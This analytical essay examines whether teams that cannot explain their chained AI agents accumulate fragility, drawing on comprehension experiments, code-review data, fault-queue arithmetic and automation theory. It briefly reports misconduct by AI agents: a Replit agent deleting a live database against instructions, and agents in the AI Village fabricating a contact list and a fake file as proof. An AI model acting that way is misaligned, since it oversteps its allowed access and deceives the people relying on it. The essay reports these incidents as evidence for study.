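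An approximate answer is less useful when software acts on it without human involvement. Shen and colleagues estimated that if a controller restarted the agent wherever a model placed the first mistake, the success rate would fall by three to eight percentage points from a baseline of 44%, partly because the controller would also abandon runs that would have succeeded. They estimated a 57% success rate for restarting at the point they chose from their measurements, but this assumes the controller never restarts a run that is going to succeed.

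A model that can explain a failure afterwards may not be able to stop it as it happens. Canale and Soulis asked some of the same models to watch runs live and intervene once. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45 points when it had read the whole failed run, but by only 31 points when it had to act live. The other three models they compared showed no clear difference between the two conditions.

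Many repairs require knowing only what kind of problem caused the failure. *Verifying the Verifiers* classifies failed coding tasks by cause, including defects in the task itself. People agreed almost completely on the classifications (a kappa of 0.93), and GPT-5.2 Codex came close (0.83) when it could run the code and read the error logs. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task, which would lead a team to fix a test that was working properly.

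## Whether teams that cannot explain their agents build up fragility

A team can often repair a chain with only a partial explanation of what went wrong. Storey and others warn that such a team later loses its understanding of how the system works and why, that faults then take longer to find and repair, and that open faults pile up from one release to the next.

In the pump chain, the people who know that the reviewer can't open the annual report might leave the company. When the next wrong growth figure reaches a customer, their successors might spend a week rewriting the reviewer's instructions, which can't fix the problem, while other faults go unfixed.

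Any of the three steps could fail. Most of the evidence comes from developers who use AI to write software rather than from teams whose agents do other work. Developers can at least read the code, but a chain's behaviour also depends on a language model that nobody can read in the same way, so its team may find it harder to keep up with how the chain works.

### Whether teams lose their account of the system

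*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* compared how well 35 students, academics and professional developers understood code they had written themselves and code they had produced with a chatbot. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand and another with Qwen3-32B, and read only the description of a third method. The researchers then planted four or five small errors in each piece of code, such as a minus in place of a plus, and timed participants as they looked for them. Participants didn't know this test was coming.

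| | Own code | Chatbot code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average length of search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per error found (adjusted) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

Participants took about 28% longer to find each error in chatbot code than in their own. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), and it was small next to the time saved, since searching took 30 seconds longer but writing with the chatbot took ten minutes less. However, each task was a single method, and participants searched for errors soon after writing the code. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task, including one who described their approach as "tests pass, zap, done," did significantly worse.

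Earlier experiments mostly agree. Shen and Tamkin found that developers who learned an unfamiliar library with AI help scored lower on a later quiz. Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a website, and those who used a coding agent remembered much less about their own code than those who used a chatbot. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference overall among 21 participants, although those who let the AI direct the work struggled to explain it. The result with coding agents is the most relevant to chains because it suggests people understand less as the AI does more.

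These experiments tested individuals, whereas cognitive debt, as Storey uses the term, affects a whole team. The only evidence about a whole team is the case of the students whose simple changes kept breaking things. Storey doesn't say how much of that team's code AI wrote. Tech Lead Journal's *From Technical Debt to Triple Debt* describes student teams in Storey's Startup Studio course that built first products in minutes, which suggests they used AI heavily. Storey also doesn't report whether the teams that kept going understood their software any better. Without that comparison, messy code could explain both problems, because it is hard to change and hard to explain.

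Teams are also reviewing less of each other's work, and review is one of the main ways a second person learns about a change. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of code changes per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that automated reviewers covered rose from about 19% to about 84%.

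Other projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers left about half as many comments per thousand changed lines as in early 2024, although part of the drop could be due to longer changes. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, nobody else reviewed or commented on 79% of the accepted changes that people wrote with AI. These figures make a loss of shared knowledge likely, but they don't measure it, because review is only one source of understanding.

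### Whether faults take longer to repair

The comprehension experiment gives a rough range for how much lost understanding slows the search for errors. Participants took 1.3 times as long to find each error in chatbot code as in their own, and 2.7 times as long in code they had never seen. A team whose members accept an agent's code without reading it is probably closer to the upper figure. Participants did not have to fix the errors, so these figures cover only part of the repair work.

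Practitioners describe much larger effects. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by software developers. One writer describes "a ten-minute fix when someone understood the system" becoming "a four-hour forensic investigation when no one does". Others report that small changes cause unexpected failures and that fixes introduce new faults.

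The review by Tavantzis and colleagues collects testimony from people who were already worried. Its search used phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so it would have missed teams that stopped reading their code and had no trouble. The number of sources peaked in March 2026, a month after a post on the subject by Storey, who is also one of the review's authors. The team left out articles that only repeated Storey's argument, and chose not to estimate how common each complaint is. The review is useful as a list of effects to measure.

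*Echoes of AI* (Borg and colleagues, 2026), which He and colleagues cite, describes an experiment in which developers took over code that other people had written with or without AI. The AI-assisted code was no harder to maintain. This suggests that the code itself was not worse, but it doesn't test Storey's claim directly, because the new developers hadn't written any of the code and started with no understanding of it.

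Data on repair times from many companies are mixed. CircleCI (2026), which runs automated tests for software teams, reported in February that only 70.8% of test runs on teams' main code succeeded, the lowest rate in over five years. The typical team took 72 minutes to get its main code working again, 13% longer than a year earlier. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in the company's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), later analysed 22 million runs from August and found that success rates had recovered and developers were fixing broken code sooner.

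If lost understanding steadily lengthened repairs, the figures should have kept getting worse as AI wrote more of the code. Teams were running more checks by August, and newer models may also have helped. Neither change requires anyone to understand the code better. But CircleCI credits the checks, which it also sells, and its figures cover only faults that automated tests catch, which are usually the easiest to find.

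### When slower repairs become a growing stock of faults

Slower repairs don't necessarily mean that faults keep piling up. Confident Commit uses Little's Law, a formula from operations research, to explain why unfinished code changes accumulate. The same formula works for faults:

open faults = new faults per month × average months to repair each one

Suppose a team has ten new faults a month and repairs each in half a month, so it has five open at any time. If it doubles its output and its fault rate per change stays the same, it will have ten open faults. If each repair also takes 2.7 times as long, it will have 27. The number then stops rising. The team is worse off than before, but if fragility is defined as a trend, it is no longer building up.

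For the stock to keep growing, repair times have to keep getting longer, faults have to arrive faster than the team can fix them, or the fixes themselves have to create faults. If each fix introduces b new faults on average, one original fault leads to this many repairs in total:

1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1 / (1 − b)

A fault takes 1.25 repairs at b = 0.2, two at 0.5 and ten at 0.9, and at 1 the repairs never end. Storey's students, who broke something with almost every change, were near that limit. A team should therefore watch closely how often its fixes break something else, because a moderate rise in b does much more harm when b is already high.

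Surveys link AI use to more frequent software failures, but they don't show that these failures accumulate. DORA's *2025 state of ai assisted software development* (2025), from a Google research group, found that people who relied more on AI reported less stable software releases, but also faster delivery and better code. In the previous year's survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% increase in instability. DORA did not establish the cause, and each survey covers one point in time. In 2025, 61% of respondents had never let an AI agent work without direct oversight, so the results are weak evidence about chained agents.

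### What a flat revert rate can miss

The best evidence against a build-up of faults comes from He and colleagues. The average number of code changes per active developer at their company rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then AI wrote about 90% of changes. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of all changes at the end than at the start, and their share of a developer's changes did not increase after the developer began to use AI. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

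The flat revert rate rules out a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. They also warn that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A developer who spots a fault may fix it with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold at the usage levels of April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. He and colleagues can't tell whether developers were fixing old defects or new ones. If many were new, faults would have risen even though the revert rate stayed flat.

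A team can revert a faulty change only if it notices the fault, traces it to that change, and can remove the change without breaking later work. Each step is harder when nobody understands the system, so losing that understanding could even lower the revert rate. The pump chain's missing footnote would never show up as a revert, because the fault was in the original design.

The company also had little time to become fragile. The share of changes written by AI rose most steeply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the data end only five months later. Output rose by about 44% in newer code, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% or so in code from before 2022. Developers working on new code are less likely to run into decisions that everyone has forgotten.

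Even a constant fault rate can strain the people who make repairs. The company's number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while its number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. At the same fault rate per change, there would be about twice as many faults per reviewer.

### Incidents with a known cause

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), published in August by the Australian government's industry department, describes a "cascading reliability failure", in which an agent accepts another's wrong output as valid and builds on it. The consequences often widen at each step. Such failures are more likely if agents hand over work in free text, share the same underlying model, or never check the final result against the original request.

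Among other remedies, Reid and colleagues recommend handoffs with fixed fields. If the pump chain's notes had included a required field for revenue from acquisitions, the software would have flagged the researcher's omission. But someone would first have had to realise that acquisitions matter, so the remedy depends on the team understanding its own work.

When harm comes from many individually reasonable actions, better records can't identify a faulty step. In such cases, Reid and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance who is responsible for a system, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one culprit. Their analysis draws on other people's studies and does not measure how often cascades occur or whether they become more common as a system ages.

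One of their examples shows how a fault can persist after people have explained it. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real. People repeatedly told them it did not exist, but they searched for it for four days until a human intervened.

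The people involved knew the cause of the fault early on, but reversing it took a long time. An accurate explanation did not help while every agent could still read the file. Using a variety of models from different companies didn't prevent the error from spreading either.

In a better-known incident in July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, despite instructions to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between test databases and live ones. Replit could choose this fix without knowing why the model had ignored its instructions, because it knew that the system's design had let the agent reach live data.

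Both incidents were single failures, so neither is evidence that faults were accumulating. They do suggest that the most useful part of a team's account is its description of the design. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combined interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, offers some support. It found that teams make agents reliable through the design of the whole system rather than through better algorithms. Teams that do this presumably need to understand the design, but the study did not compare them with teams that don't.

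### Speed, weak tests and unclear ownership

A team that can't explain its agents often also works fast, tests too little and lacks a clear owner for each part. Any of these could cause the same symptoms of fragility.

Making more changes increases the total number of faults, even if each change is as safe as before. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify reviewed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo changes after output rose. These measures would be sensible even if every engineer understood every change. A fair test of Storey's claim therefore has to count faults per change rather than total faults.

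Weak tests are a plausible explanation for the poor results in early 2026, because results improved when teams ran more checks. DORA's researchers also suspect that AI makes releases less stable where testing and release procedures haven't kept up. Their survey can't confirm this, but the explanation fits the CircleCI data better than a steady loss of understanding does.

Unclear ownership can delay a repair before anyone tries to understand the fault. Reid and colleagues give the example of agents that act through an account shared by several people, so a company can identify the agent at fault but not the person who authorised its action. *On Autopilot?* found that AI-assisted changes by people with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than changes by core members. A study could separate the delay due to unclear ownership from the effect of poor understanding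 by recording both when someone starts work on a fault and when they explain it.

Causation may also run the other way, with complex code leaving teams unable to explain their systems. Some developers quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues describe a loop in which AI produces needlessly complex code, the complexity makes the code harder to understand, and that makes the complexity harder to recognise and remove. In that case, simplifying the code would help more than training people to explain the system.

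### How far older theory carries over

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody planned, and they are tightly coupled, meaning each step follows quickly from the last with little slack or chance to stop. Perrow's leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults combined in a way the operators couldn't understand at the time.

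The pump chain is less dangerous by this standard. Its agents work in a fixed order, and the team can hold a report for a day or run the chain again. A chain that issues refunds or deletes files is more tightly coupled, because its actions take effect at once. Agents that share files, as in the AI Village, have more ways to interact unexpectedly. Teams can loosen the coupling by adding approval steps and saving copies, which reactor operators often can't do once a fault has begun.

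Perrow's theory only partly supports Storey. It predicts that complex systems will surprise the people who run them, but it also implies that better understanding won't prevent this. Perrow recommended changing the system or doing without it. Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity, and Singh and Pawar's checks had a similar drawback, because removing wrong numbers left gaps in the reports.

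The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is closer to Storey's argument. Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the tasks that designers could not automate, including taking over when the automation fails. These are often the hardest tasks, and operators lose the skills for them because they get less practice as the automation becomes more reliable.

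This applies well to the pump team, whose members may look closely at the chain only when a customer complains. It would also explain why better models don't necessarily make a team better at repairs. Even so, if a new model causes a tenth as many failures and each takes twice as long to repair, the team spends 80% less time on repairs. Bainbridge's operators also had to act within minutes, while a software team can usually study a trace, rerun the chain or ask another agent for help. The comparison is strongest where a person has to step in while the agents are still working.

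### A study that would settle it

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) notes that no study has examined which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. A company with many similar agent systems could run such a study by randomly assigning its teams to two groups for a year.

Teams in one group would keep a written account of what each agent reads and why the team designed it that way. Every month, two members would explain a part of the system they hadn't built. The other teams would spend the same number of hours writing more tests, because otherwise the first group might do better just from slowing down. Every team would use the same models, update them on the same day and have a named owner for each system. An interviewer who didn't know the groups would question all the teams about their designs, to check that the explanations had worked.

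LaPosta proposes measures that would suit such a study. Three are especially useful:

- **Time to explain** runs from the first complaint to an account of the fault that matches its real cause.
- **Time to reverse** runs from the complaint until the team has undone the bad decisions and the system works again.
- **Recurrence** is the share of faults that come back in the same workflow, for example within three months.

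The researchers would plant a fault in a copy of each team's system every month, so they would know the real cause. They would also track natural faults, which may be harder to diagnose, and count how many fixes broke something else.

The study could detect a big effect without being very large. Suppose that about two thirds of faults take between a third and three times the typical time to explain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that time, the researchers would need about 40 independent faults in each group. Faults within a team tend to be similar, so with ten faults per team and a within-team correlation of 0.2, they would need about eleven teams in each group. Detecting the 28% difference from the comprehension experiment would take about eight times as many teams. Showing that a gap was growing, which matters most for fragility, would also take more teams.

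| Result over the year | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Both groups explain and repair faults equally fast | More tests work as well as more understanding |
| Teams without an account are slower by a constant amount | Lost understanding has a cost, but fragility is not building up |
| The gap widens, and more faults recur or follow from fixes | Lost understanding builds up fragility |
| Teams with an account are slower | The hours would be better spent on tests |

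A third group could let agents find and repair the faults without anyone reading the code, as StrongDM does. If this group repaired faults as quickly as the others and the faults recurred no more often, a team would not need to be able to explain its own system. Storey's warning would then apply mainly to faults that the agents can't repair, which the researchers could count.
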